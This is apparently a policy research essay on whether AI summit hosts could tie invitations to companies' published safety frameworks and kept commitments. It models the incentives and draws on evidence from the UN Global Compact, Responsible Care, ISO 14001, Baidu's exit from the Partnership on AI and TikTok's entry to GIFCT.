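It is unclear whether any signatory, Chinese or Western, has lost a seat or its place on the official list because of a breach. The Future of Life Institute still listed Zhipu and Mistral as signatories in its 2026 index and noted that neither had published a framework. Neither company seems to have lost its status sixteen months after the deadline, but the institute's table is not the official list, which the British government maintains.

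A company's exclusion from a summit would be much harder to detect. Hosts do not normally announce whom they decided not to invite, and a company has no reason to publicise being refused an invitation. The New Delhi summit is the only one held since the deadline passed, and so few Chinese participants came that it was a poor test of whether a host would turn Zhipu away.

Two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026, two months after the index criticised them for weakening their promises. The briefing was not a summit, and weakening the promises may not have breached them, but the criticism evidently did not keep either company out of a prominent forum.

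The visible consequences so far are bad grades and some critical press coverage. The index that gave Zhipu a D- appeared in July 2026, the same month as the company's large share sale.

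## How could an invitation be made conditional on safety conduct?

To get safety work in return for a seat, a host would have to let a company get or keep the seat only if it had signed stated safety commitments and could show that it had kept them. No AI summit host is known to have tried this, but sponsors of environmental programmes have long offered companies a good reputation in exchange for work the law does not require.

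### Voluntary clubs

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. A company that joins takes on costs it could have avoided, for instance by setting up a system to manage its environmental impact, and the public gets a cleaner environment. In return, the company can advertise its membership. Economists call the reputation that comes with membership a club good, because any number of members can use it at once but the club can deny it to outsiders.

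Potoski and Prakash's main example is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. Setting up the required system at one facility and hiring an outside auditor cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000, and certified companies then had to prepare for an audit every year. Potoski and Prakash compare the cost of the first certification to an initiation fee and the continuing work to membership dues. Signing the Seoul commitments costs a company almost nothing, and so far nobody has enforced the continuing work that signatories promised.

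Members of any such club are tempted to enjoy its reputation without doing the work. Outsiders mostly can't see what happens inside a factory or an AI lab, so they give a cheating member the same credit as an honest one until somebody exposes the cheating. If too many members cheat, the reputation becomes worthless for everyone. Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits help against deliberate cheating, while the management system helps companies that break rules out of ignorance.

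An invitation also does less for a company's reputation if everyone gets one. A place at a summit as large as the one in Paris would have been a weak reward for safety work, but a place in a small closed session might be a reasonable one.

A host should also take credit only for conduct that its condition brought about. Potoski and Prakash apply this standard to membership, counting only the conduct it adds to what a company would have done anyway. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks although no summit host had made a seat depend on it, so a host that had required the delay would have gained nothing by doing so.

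### A model of one summit

A simple model shows when a company would keep its commitments. Let V be the value of the company's standing with the seat, and O the value of the standing it could get without the seat, through other forums, its home government or its products. The company gives up c by keeping the commitments. If it breaks them, there is a chance q that somebody finds the breach and the host takes the seat away.

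The company has three choices:

- It signs and keeps the commitments, which pays V − c.
- It signs and breaks them, which pays (1 − q)V + qO.
- It stays out, which pays O.

Keeping the commitments is at least as good as breaking them if V − c ≥ (1 − q)V + qO. This simplifies to:

q(V − O) ≥ c

The left side is what a cheating company should expect to lose, and the right side is what it saves by cheating. Because q is at most 1, a company that meets this condition also does at least as well inside the club as outside it.

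Suppose V is 10 and c is 2. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured what a summit seat is worth to an AI company, but they show how much depends on the outside option.

| Outside option (O) | Loss if the seat goes (V − O) | Chance of losing the seat needed to deter a breach (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | At least one third |
| 8 | 2 | 1, meaning certainty |
| 9 | 1 | No chance is high enough |

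In the last row, even certain loss of the seat costs the company 1, while cheating saves it 2.

If q is close to zero, the best choice is to sign the commitments and break them. With O at 4, this yields almost 10, compared with 8 for keeping the commitments and 4 for staying out. This is roughly the situation under the Seoul commitments. Zhipu and Mistral are publicly known to have missed the deadline for a safety framework, but neither is known to have lost a seat over it. Discovery therefore does little to raise q unless the host acts on it.

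The model wrongly predicts that every company will sign as long as V is larger than O, because even a company that breaks the commitments does no worse than one that stays out. Most Chinese developers have not signed. One reason is that hosts gave companies like Alibaba a seat without asking them to sign. Signing may also have drawbacks that the model leaves out, such as disapproval in Beijing.

It also leaves out embarrassment. If exposure lowers the company's payoff by a further amount r, the condition becomes q(V − O + r) ≥ c. With O at 4 and r at 2, the required chance of losing the seat falls from a third to a quarter, so publicity can partly make up for a weak penalty. Publicity doesn't help when O is 9, because keeping the commitments is then worth only 8, and a company that feared exposure would stay away.

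### Delays and mistakes

In the model, a company that cheats loses its seat immediately. In practice, a company that broke its promises after the New Delhi summit would already have attended that summit, and the host could only refuse it a place in Geneva sixteen months later. If the company values the later seat at three quarters of an immediate one, the necessary chance rises from a third to four ninths when O is 4.

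Mistakenly excluding honest companies has a similar effect. Suppose an honest company also has a chance f of losing its seat because a reviewer misreads a document or believes a false report. The condition then becomes (q − f)(V − O) ≥ c, and if f is 10%, q has to be about 43%. A host that punishes companies on weak evidence could therefore reduce their reason to behave well, even if it catches more real breaches.

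This suggests asking for conduct that costs the company little and that others can easily see. If publishing a framework costs 0.5, a one-in-four chance of losing the seat is enough even with O at 8. If shelving an important model for months costs 5, the chance must be at least five in six with O at 4, and with O at 8 even certain loss of the seat is not enough. A company might publish a decent framework and do some testing to keep its seat, but it is unlikely to cancel a flagship product.

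### What a host can check

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Judging its quality is harder, but the Seoul text, as archived by AGORA, provides some tests. It states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" and that companies should explain how they chose those thresholds. A reviewer can therefore fail a document that only promises to avoid "unacceptable risk", without deciding how much risk is too much.

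Other parts of the text are less useful to a reviewer. For example, companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that no outsiders are involved.

Whether a company follows its framework is harder still to check, because most of the evidence is inside the company. A host needs testers from outside the company and may have none of its own. Velasco and colleagues pointed out that the early summits benefited from their hosts' expertise in advanced AI safety, and that later hosts might have less of it.

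A host could borrow expertise from the international network of AI safety institutes. In a January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues listed Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European AI Office among its members, but not China. They warned that relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded. A Chinese company could fairly complain if its attendance were decided by a group that China did not belong to.

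The Paris Call, a declaration signed in November 2026, could eventually produce better evidence. It came out of a meeting of governments, companies and researchers that President Macron hosted on 9 November, mostly by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. Developers also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

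If the repository appears, a summit host could check whether anyone independent had tested a company's latest model. But the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and its proportionality qualification makes it easy for developers to refuse a test.

In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, promises to track progress on past and future summit commitments. The host could use this tracking as further evidence, which would save it some work. But the tracker would rely mostly on what companies make public, so it would be better at finding missing documents than skipped tests.

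Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to unreleased models. If it did, Chinese developers might be legally unable to meet a host's requirement for a British or American test before release. The host could instead accept a test by an independent institute in the company's own country, if the institute used a published method and published its results. Foreign evaluators could then repeat some of the tests once the model was available, particularly if its weights were open.

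### Four designs

A host could make an invitation conditional on safety conduct in at least four ways, which differ in how much work they require from the host and how easily a company could get around them.

| Design | Who checks | What evidence is enough | How a company could satisfy the form without the substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published safety framework as an entry condition | The host's staff, with a public checklist | A public document with thresholds, examples and a procedure for crossing them | Choose vague thresholds, or set them so high that no model reaches them |
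| Better seats for better conduct | A panel of technical experts | Independent test results and the company's record of release decisions | Train models to pass the known tests, or publish only the flattering results |
| Renewal at each summit | A reviewer who stays on from one summit to the next | A report on each major model since the last summit, with reasons for any change to the framework | Resubmit last year's report, or release a risky model just after the review |
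| Suspension with a route back | A panel independent of the host | A documented breach and the company's reply, then proof that it has fixed the problem | Rewrite the document but not the practice, or attend through an investor or trade association |

A published safety framework is the easiest condition to apply because the host can tell at once whether the document exists. A company that publishes nothing is almost certain to lose its invitation. The host should also check that the framework links each threshold to a decision. xAI's framework lacks these links, but a quick reader might have passed it because its numerical thresholds look rigorous.

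The drawback of this design is that a company has to meet the condition only once, before the summit. It could publish a good framework in May, attend in June and weaken the text in July. The invitation would also give it no reason to follow the framework, since the host looks only at the document.

**Tiered access** would let every company attend but reserve speaking slots and closed sessions for those with a good safety record. The main advantage is that officials would stay in contact with the companies they are most worried about. A company that lost these privileges would also have less reason to withdraw from the summit process than one that was excluded.

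The penalty is smaller for the same reason. If a speaking slot is worth 10 and plain attendance 7, a company that loses the slot but still attends loses 3. With c at 2, the chance of demotion has to be two thirds to deter a breach, twice the chance needed with full exclusion and O at 4.

Ranking companies is also much more contentious than checking whether a document exists. Zhipu and Alibaba were only a hundredth of a point apart in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which would be an absurd reason to give only one of them a speaking slot. A host that chose this design would do better to set a few yes-or-no requirements for each grade of seat and announce them before it knows which companies will pass.

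Under **renewal at each summit**, a company would lose its place unless it showed what it had done on safety since the last meeting. Some of the evidence should already exist, because the Seoul signatories promised to publish their reasons whenever they changed their approach. A reviewer could ask for the old and new versions of the company's safety framework, and for the tests behind each major release.

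This design would deal best with a company that publishes a framework and then forgets about it. A company could still time a model's release to avoid one review, but the next report would have to cover that model. The penalty would come late, which is a weakness when summits are more than a year apart. Reporting would also tend to become a routine that the policy team handles without involving the engineers. A reviewer could reduce this risk by picking one model without warning and asking for its full test record.

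**Suspension with a route back** would let the organisers act between summits, for example after a company had released a model that it should have held back under its own framework. The suspension needs a route back because a permanently banned company stays excluded whatever it does, and so has no reason to fix anything. But if a company can return by sending a letter of regret, the suspension is barely a penalty.

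It would also require the fairest procedure of the four. The panel would have to tell the company what it was accused of, hear its answer and publish a decision with reasons. Otherwise, wrongful suspensions would do the damage described above, and many people would see the suspension of a Chinese company as a diplomatic move. The summits currently have no body that could do this.

The best option is probably a published framework with renewal at each summit, applied only to the most valuable seats. Companies would be graded pass or fail instead of ranked. Organizers could add suspension later if they ever have the staff for it.

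### The next host has to apply the same rule

A company that expects the next host to drop the condition can ignore it once the current summit is over. If there is an even chance that the next host will drop it, the chance of discovering a violation must double from a third to two thirds for the threat of losing the next invitation to deter the company. Adding the earlier discount for delay raises the required chance to almost nine in ten, which is more than any reviewer could promise for conduct inside a company.

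Companies have good reason to expect a change. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticized the lack of formal monitoring and noted that the United Arab Emirates' plans to co-host in 2027 and host in 2028 were unconfirmed. A Swiss promise about the 2028 summit would therefore mean little without the Emirati government's agreement.

Velasco and colleagues suggested several repairs, though they were thinking about continuity in general:

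- A "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts would coordinate the summits.
- A small core team would stay on from one summit to the next, alongside staff appointed by each host.
- Interim meetings of ministers and technical experts would track progress on earlier commitments.

The reviewer would fit naturally within the core team, and interim meetings would shorten the delay between a breach and its consequences. But the memo also left each host with the final say over its summit's deliverables, and warned that too many fixed rules could put countries off. In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues had to argue again for a more durable secretariat.

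Hosts could start without a permanent secretariat. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could publish the same one-page rule before the Geneva summit and commit to reading the same reviewer's report. Britain already maintains the official list of Seoul signatories and could add a link to each company's framework, or leave a blank where there is none. These steps would cost very little, and later hosts would find them slightly embarrassing to ignore.

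Other forums, such as the G20, could use the same test for inviting AI companies, so that a breach would put more than one invitation at risk. Libnanews reported that the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be prominent when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to advance international standards. It also reported that Japan's Prime Minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so even governments that signed the Paris Call may find it difficult to agree on a single test.

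### The same rule for American and European companies

The condition has to apply to every developer, including the host country's own. If it applied only to Chinese companies, it would in effect be a sanction, and Beijing could easily argue against it.

Applying the same rule to every company could still have a very unequal result. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, five had both signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework by June: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five are American or have American owners. A rule requiring both steps would have excluded Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

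A different condition would favour different companies. If hosts required a signature on the Paris Call, Mistral would qualify but Google and Meta would not, because *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they had not signed. Neither of the two published lists of signatories includes a Chinese company. Stanciuc counts ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, while the Government of the Netherlands names nine, without Sakana AI.

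A host could be tempted to choose a condition that its favourite companies already meet. The deadline for publishing safety frameworks fell on the day the Paris summit opened in February 2025, and Mistral had not published one. If France had strictly required a published framework for attendance, it would have had to exclude its own leading developer. France would probably not have done that over a voluntary pledge, but if it had made an exception for Mistral, Zhipu could reasonably have asked for one too.

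Checking only that a framework exists would also be unfair because leading American developers would pass despite having weakened their earlier promises to pause, while Zhipu would fail. Zhipu would deserve to fail, but the host should also ask the American companies to justify what they removed. This is another reason for renewal, since a one-time entry condition would never apply to the companies that published first.

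A fair rule must also specify which companies it covers. A developer just behind the leaders can claim that the Seoul commitments do not apply to it yet. A host could avoid this argument by treating any request to join a session on advanced AI as acceptance of the rule. A company that says its models are too weak to need a safety framework would then have little reason to attend.

### Existing proposals

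No published proposal appears to make a company's seat at an AI summit depend on its safety conduct. Velasco and colleagues come closest, because they favoured a core track on advanced AI with periodically reviewed participation criteria. But those criteria don't cover how companies behave, so a careless developer would qualify more easily than a careful one if its model were better.

The memo is still a useful starting point because it includes periodic reviews and a smaller group in which membership might confer some standing. Its many authors include someone from Google DeepMind and several experts at Chinese institutions, so people on both sides have at least considered fixed criteria. The memo states that they do not all agree with every recommendation.

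In June 2026, AI executives offered the G7 leaders a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. The recommendation is about standards for companies, but a seat at a summit could be one way to enforce them.

The Paris Call also says that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage companies to put safety and security first, but it doesn't say which incentives or who would provide them. A summit invitation would be one such incentive, and the governments that signed could propose it without negotiating a new principle. Switzerland is on neither list of signatories.

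Other proposals for reforming the summits have mostly concerned people who struggle to take part. Brookings, for example, asked the Geneva organisers to include civil society groups in designing the agenda and to support participants facing visa and budget barriers. Those groups might welcome safety conditions on companies' invitations, but their own access is a more immediate concern.

### A rule for Geneva

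The Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027, just over seven months after the Paris Call. The first Seoul signatories had slightly longer to write their frameworks. If Switzerland announced a condition in January, companies would have about five months to meet it, which should be enough because they can now copy from many published examples.

Switzerland would probably not want to restrict attendance at the whole summit. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that the Swiss communications office told an online meeting it was working out how to make the summit inclusive. The condition could therefore apply only to AI developers that want a main-stage speaking slot or a place in a closed session on advanced AI. A developer that did not meet the condition could still attend the rest of the summit, as could everyone else.

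To qualify, a company would sign the Seoul commitments and publish a document containing:

- thresholds for dangerous misuse, including cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and for loss of control
- an example of a test result that would cross each threshold
- the procedure that would follow, and who in the company makes the decision
- a summary of the tests on its most capable released model, saying who ran them
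- a dated record of changes, with reasons

Three reviewers could check about twenty such documents in a few weeks. Switzerland might appoint one, ask the United Arab Emirates for another and choose a third from a Chinese research institute. No reviewer would judge a company from their own country. The reviewers would publish a yes or no for each item. Because the aim is to get better frameworks, a company that submitted a draft by the end of April would have time to correct it.

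The organisers could test the checklist on companies beforehand at BAKOM's Road to Geneva events. They have already taken advice from outsiders. On 1 April 2026, BAKOM's vice-director and an ambassador from the foreign ministry helped moderate a roundtable on the summit, according to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026).

Past failures should not count against a company that now does the required safety work. Potoski and Prakash note that ISO 14001 accepts companies with poor compliance records if they pay the costs of meeting the standard, whereas some American government programmes admit only those with a superior record. A host that applied the stricter approach would exclude Zhipu for missing the 2025 deadline, and the prospect of an invitation would then give Zhipu no reason to publish anything in 2027.

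Zhipu would find this condition fairly easy to meet. It says it has an internal plan for controlling future AI and a threshold for notifying a regulator, so much of the work would be writing these up for the public. Moonshot would have to sign as well. DeepSeek would probably ignore the condition, but it could still send someone to the open part of the summit.

Switzerland should also wait to announce speakers until they have qualified. The Global Times praised the Security Council's invitation to DeepSeek and Moonshot before the meeting had begun, so a company can gain much of the prestige as soon as its invitation is public. If Switzerland announced Zhipu as a speaker in March and withdrew the slot in June, Zhipu would already have received part of the reward, and the withdrawal would start a diplomatic row.

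The condition would be hardest to enforce in early June if only American companies had qualified. A closed session on advanced AI without Mistral or any Chinese developer would look terrible for a neutral host, and the organisers would be under great pressure to waive the condition. The companies know this, and some might wait to see whether Switzerland gives in. Switzerland should therefore announce the condition only if it is prepared to hold the session with just the companies that pass.

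## What happened when other bodies made membership conditional?

No summit has tried such a condition, so the best evidence on whether it would work comes from other bodies that companies join partly for their reputation. Three programmes for environmental and social standards have existed long enough for researchers to measure how members behave. The research suggests that most companies will produce the paperwork they need to stay in, but are much less likely to make expensive improvements to their conduct unless outsiders check. There is less data on two technology bodies, but they are relevant because each dealt with a Chinese or Chinese-owned company.

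### The UN Global Compact removes companies that don't report

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, is a programme for companies that endorse ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company sends a letter of commitment from its chief executive. It must then publish a yearly report on what it has done. The Seoul commitments also combine a pledge with a promise to publish, but the Compact penalises companies that publish nothing.

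The Compact announced this penalty in 2004 and first used it in January 2008, when it removed 394 companies, according to CSRwire, a corporate news service. It expelled 657 in 2014, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. In the second half of that year, it expelled 372 companies, or 10% of the participants due to report, but 729 new companies joined.

The UN Global Compact's official list of participants it has removed, *Delisted Participants*, had 16,095 names by August 2024. The number of companies is somewhat lower because some of those listed, such as the Finnish branch of Junior Chamber International, are not businesses. Under the *Delisting and Rejoining Policy* (2024), removed participants may no longer use the Compact's name or logo, and the Compact's website gives the reason for their removal.

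The Compact does remove members, but for not reporting. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, note that the Compact does not verify the reports and sets few requirements for their content. Georg Kell, its executive director, said in 2010 that the Compact "does not make judgments" and had deliberately kept the barrier to entry low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others.

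Berliner and Prakash tested whether this worked, using data on about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to the Compact, so they combined three methods:

- Differences-in-differences compares how members changed after joining with how other companies changed over the same period.
- Propensity score matching pairs members with non-members that looked equally likely to join.
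- Instrumental variables use some outside factor that affects whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its conduct.

Members did worse than non-members on the aspects of human rights and environmental performance that are costly to change, and better only on superficial ones. Critics call this "bluewashing", after the blue of the UN flag.

The threat of removal was weak for most of this period. A new member could go four years without reporting before the Compact removed it, until a change in 2009 cut the limit to two years. The study also can't show whether the threat made more companies file reports, because it measures conduct rather than reporting. But its findings are a reason for concern if a summit host plans only to check whether a safety framework exists. The host would probably get more frameworks, and some companies would use them to look safer than they are.

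### Responsible Care before and after outside checks

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between individual chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. AI developers could easily end up in the same position after a serious accident.

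*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the Chemical Manufacturers Association required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt its Responsible Care programme. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but it chose how much and could start with office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

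One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In theory the association would expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by the time of the study it had not expelled any for doing so.

King and Lenox compared companies in Responsible Care with companies outside it. The comparison matters because the whole industry was becoming cleaner, mainly through public pressure and more efficient production, as Lenox said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Anyone who looked only at members would have credited the programme with improvements that were happening anyway. Berliner and Prakash summarise the finding as follows: members did little for the environment beyond what they would have done without joining. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit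 sanctions.

Research on conditional membership also explains how a common standard can do harm. Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, which gives outsiders some idea of which ones are serious. A standard that everyone adopts on paper can create a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. Summit seats could have the same effect if a host gave them to every company with a respectable-looking document.

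Responsible Care introduced third-party monitoring in 2005. According to Berliner and Prakash, a study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. This is the closest thing here to a direct test of outside checks, because the programme had already run for years without them. Other things about the industry and the membership may also have changed, but this before-and-after comparison is more persuasive than comparing two unrelated programmes.

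King has since argued that successful programmes need impartial checks and an outside threat, either from campaign groups or from possible government regulation (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The American nuclear industry's association, for example, twice passed its own assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The Swiss government has no comparable regulator to turn to if a Chinese developer ignores its framework.

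### Did ISO 14001 improve companies, or attract good ones?

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has required outside audits from the start. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining improved their compliance with the Clean Air Act.

Well-run plants may be more likely to seek certification, in which case certified plants would break fewer rules even if the standard did nothing. Prakash and Potoski address this possibility in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* with a treatment-effects analysis.

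This kind of analysis generally has two steps. Researchers first estimate how likely each plant was to join, given what they know about it. They then compare compliance between plants that joined and plants that didn't, correcting for hidden qualities that may have influenced both joining and compliance. For example, if a plant joins when nothing in its record suggests it would, it may have an unusually conscientious manager. The correction is meant to separate the manager's effect on compliance from the standard's.

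The correction depends on an accurate model of why plants join. It works best when some factor affects whether a plant joins but does not otherwise affect compliance, and such factors are hard to find. The result is therefore good evidence that certification helped, but weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would have given.

Other studies of ISO 14001, which Berliner and Prakash review, disagree with each other:

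- In Mexico, certified facilities reported better compliance with the law, though this relied on their own word.
- In Britain, certification did not improve facilities' regulatory performance.
- One study found that joining reduced pollution, while another found some evidence that it made no difference to environmental performance.

Audits seem to help on balance, but they do not guarantee better conduct. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the fear of losing the certificate, because plants that were breaking rules by accident would improve with a better management system even without that threat.

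The law may also partly explain the American result. A certified plant still had to obey the Clean Air Act, so an auditor who found a problem could warn its managers about a possible fine. A Chinese developer that neglects its Seoul commitments faces no such fine at home unless Chinese law requires the same thing.

### Baidu leaves the Partnership on AI

Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined the Partnership on AI in October 2018 as its first Chinese member. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had set up the group to develop good practice with academics and ethicists. The group said Baidu's arrival made it "a little more global", and its director called this an important step towards a truly global partnership. CNN (2018) reported the director's statement alongside the growing trade war between the United States and China. Like the hosts in Seoul six years later, the group evidently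 valued having a Chinese company involved for its own sake.

Baidu left the Partnership on AI in 2020. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, which summarises a Wired report from that June, says the company cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. In a statement carried by the Indian government website IndiaAI, Baidu said it still shared the partnership's vision and was discussing whether to renew. There is no sign that the partnership expelled Baidu or accused it of breaking any rule.

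The financial explanation for Baidu's departure from the Partnership on AI is hard to accept at face value. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Wired's estimate that companies pay a few hundred thousand dollars for membership. That is less than a hundredth of 1% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. According to the article, experts thought worsening US-China relations were a more important reason. Their inference is plausible, but Baidu did not confirm it. A department with a shrinking budget might also cancel a membership that the company could easily afford.

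Both explanations are discouraging for a summit host. If Baidu left because of the fee, it valued the standing that came with membership at less than a few hundred thousand dollars, and some of the safety work a host might want probably costs more than that. If it left because of politics, better membership terms would not have kept it. A seat may have become more valuable since 2020 as governments have taken more interest in AI, but this case gives no reason to assume its value is large.

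### TikTok's six-year wait

TikTok, owned by the Chinese-founded company ByteDance, wanted membership much more than Baidu did. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit through which technology companies cooperate against terrorist material online. Members share "hashes", digital fingerprints that let one platform recognise a video that another has already identified.

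TikTok applied to join the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2019. In January 2025, replying to a British government letter about the murder of three girls in Southport, TikTok wrote that GIFCT had still not approved its application (*Letter on Southport*, 2025). It said it met GIFCT's public criteria and asked Britain, which advised GIFCT, to support its membership. GIFCT admitted TikTok later that year, and the company announced this in November in *Combatting extremism and radicalisation* (2025).

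GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists six membership criteria, including a public ban on terrorist activity, a way for users to report content and appeal, regular transparency reports and a commitment to human rights. GIFCT's members and Operating Board must also confirm each new member, so meeting the criteria does not guarantee admission. The founding companies Meta, Microsoft and YouTube sit on that board, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. Meta and YouTube compete directly with TikTok.

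Neither TikTok's letter nor GIFCT's report explains the delay. There is some evidence that TikTok's conduct gave GIFCT reason to hesitate. *It is (still) shockingly easy to find terrorist content on TikTok* (Smith, O'Connor and Keneally, March 2023) reported that a few hours of searching had turned up material related to the 2019 Christchurch attack, the sort of content GIFCT exists to remove. But a fair comparison would require the same search on YouTube and Facebook, whose owners were already members.

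Other evidence makes conduct less convincing as the whole explanation. TikTok completed a mentorship programme that GIFCT ran with Tech Against Terrorism, a similar body, and took part in three of GIFCT's working groups. Tech Against Terrorism then admitted TikTok in September 2022 (Southey, 2022, *Announcing Tech Against Terrorism's Newest Member*), but TikTok waited three more years to join GIFCT.

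Governments were concerned about who owned the company. When TikTok wanted to join the Christchurch Call, a separate initiative against terrorist content, it faced questions about ByteDance and the Chinese government's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary. In answers that New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released, TikTok said the subsidiary had no influence over its operations. The questions also covered how TikTok handled moderation, livestreams and recommendations. This exchange does not show how GIFCT's board reasoned.

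GIFCT did admit TikTok, so ownership was evidently not an absolute bar. By then, GIFCT had brought its support for applicants in-house, and it admitted a record seven members that year, including Snap and Anthropic, so TikTok may have benefited from faster processing. X, another founding member and competitor, had also left the board in late 2024, according to Stabile (2025), in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*. It is therefore impossible to tell whether ownership or conduct was decisive, and competition or slow administration could have mattered as much as either.

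TikTok does seem to have done some work because of its application. It went through the mentorship and kept attending working groups for years without a guarantee of membership. It is unclear how much this improved its removal of terrorist content, because TikTok had legal and commercial reasons to improve anyway.

### What a summit host could copy

Requiring companies to publish something should work reasonably well at a summit. GIFCT reports that six of the companies it advised in 2025 made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first transparency report. These numbers are small and self-reported, and new laws may have contributed, but GIFCT's membership criteria include both documents.

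Outside checks seem to matter more than the threat of removal alone, but they are harder to copy. An ISO 14001 auditor visits a plant, whereas a summit host has no right to enter an AI company. The host would have to require companies to give independent testers access, at least for the most valuable seats. Otherwise the arrangement would resemble the Global Compact, which catches missing reports but few false ones.

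A summit rule could perhaps work despite the long gap between summits, since even the Compact used to let new members go four years without reporting. The changing hosts are a bigger problem. Responsible Care took about sixteen years to add general third-party monitoring, and it had a trade association's support throughout. A summit rule would have to survive many changes of host to last that long.

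Companies also lose less by being excluded from a summit. A factory can show customers its ISO 14001 certificate all year, and a GIFCT member can use a database of about 2.4 million hashes every day. A summit seat lasts two days, plus any publicity before and after. Despite GIFCT's benefits, X ended its membership in 2025, officially to focus on its own safety work. A host could make its seats more valuable by adding places in technical working groups between summits. TikTok apparently found GIFCT's working groups worth attending even as a non-member.

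The biggest difference is probably diplomatic. The Compact can expel hundreds of companies in six months because it doesn't depend on any one of them, and many are small, little-known firms. A summit host chooses from perhaps twenty leading developers and wants some of them there because of their nationality. The host would be tempted to overlook a missing test, much as the Partnership on AI would presumably have been reluctant to lose its only Chinese member.

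A host could also refuse a company that had met the condition for diplomatic reasons. TikTok said it met GIFCT's public criteria and still waited, while its competitors had a say in the decision. A Chinese developer in the same position would reasonably conclude that the host was not following its published rule, and would have little reason to keep paying for safety work. A host can reduce this risk by publishing its reasons, setting a deadline for its decisions and keeping rival companies off the panel. These measures would also make it more awkward for the host to admit a favoured company that had not met the condition.

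## Would conditions or exclusion drive Chinese companies away?

A Chinese company that dislikes a summit's conditions can decline to attend and seek recognition in Shanghai instead. Some people would therefore invite Chinese companies without conditions. Others would set conditions or exclude the companies. People in Britain publicly debated much of this before the Bletchley summit, although that debate was about China's government, not companies such as Alibaba or Tencent.

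### The case for an open invitation

According to the Financial Times, British ministers first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". They then decided to invite China. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*.

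Their main concern was that if only American and European developers follow a safety rule, a dangerous model from Hangzhou can still do harm in Britain. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said that the world could not have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everyone else (City A.M.'s *UK minister*). Sir Patrick Vallance, until recently the government's chief scientific adviser, thought it was never sensible to exclude the leaders in a field (The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit*, 2023).

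Some researchers also argued that China would be more likely to follow rules it had helped to write. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, reported this view from an expert workshop at GovAI. Several participants saw the summit as a rare opportunity because China was unlikely to get into discussions at the OECD or the G7, and its own AI policy might soon become harder to influence. These participants thought export controls on chips would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models.

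Even Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher policy on China, broadly welcomed the invitation. He accepted that China might watch what others were doing and then go its own way, but he didn't want to exclude it before discussions had started.

### The case for keeping them out

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to cancel the invitation. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes her as saying that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that engaging with China only made Britain look weak. Both worried that a place at the summit might make China's use of AI look more acceptable. The same worry applies to inviting a company that sells surveillance systems or works for the armed forces.

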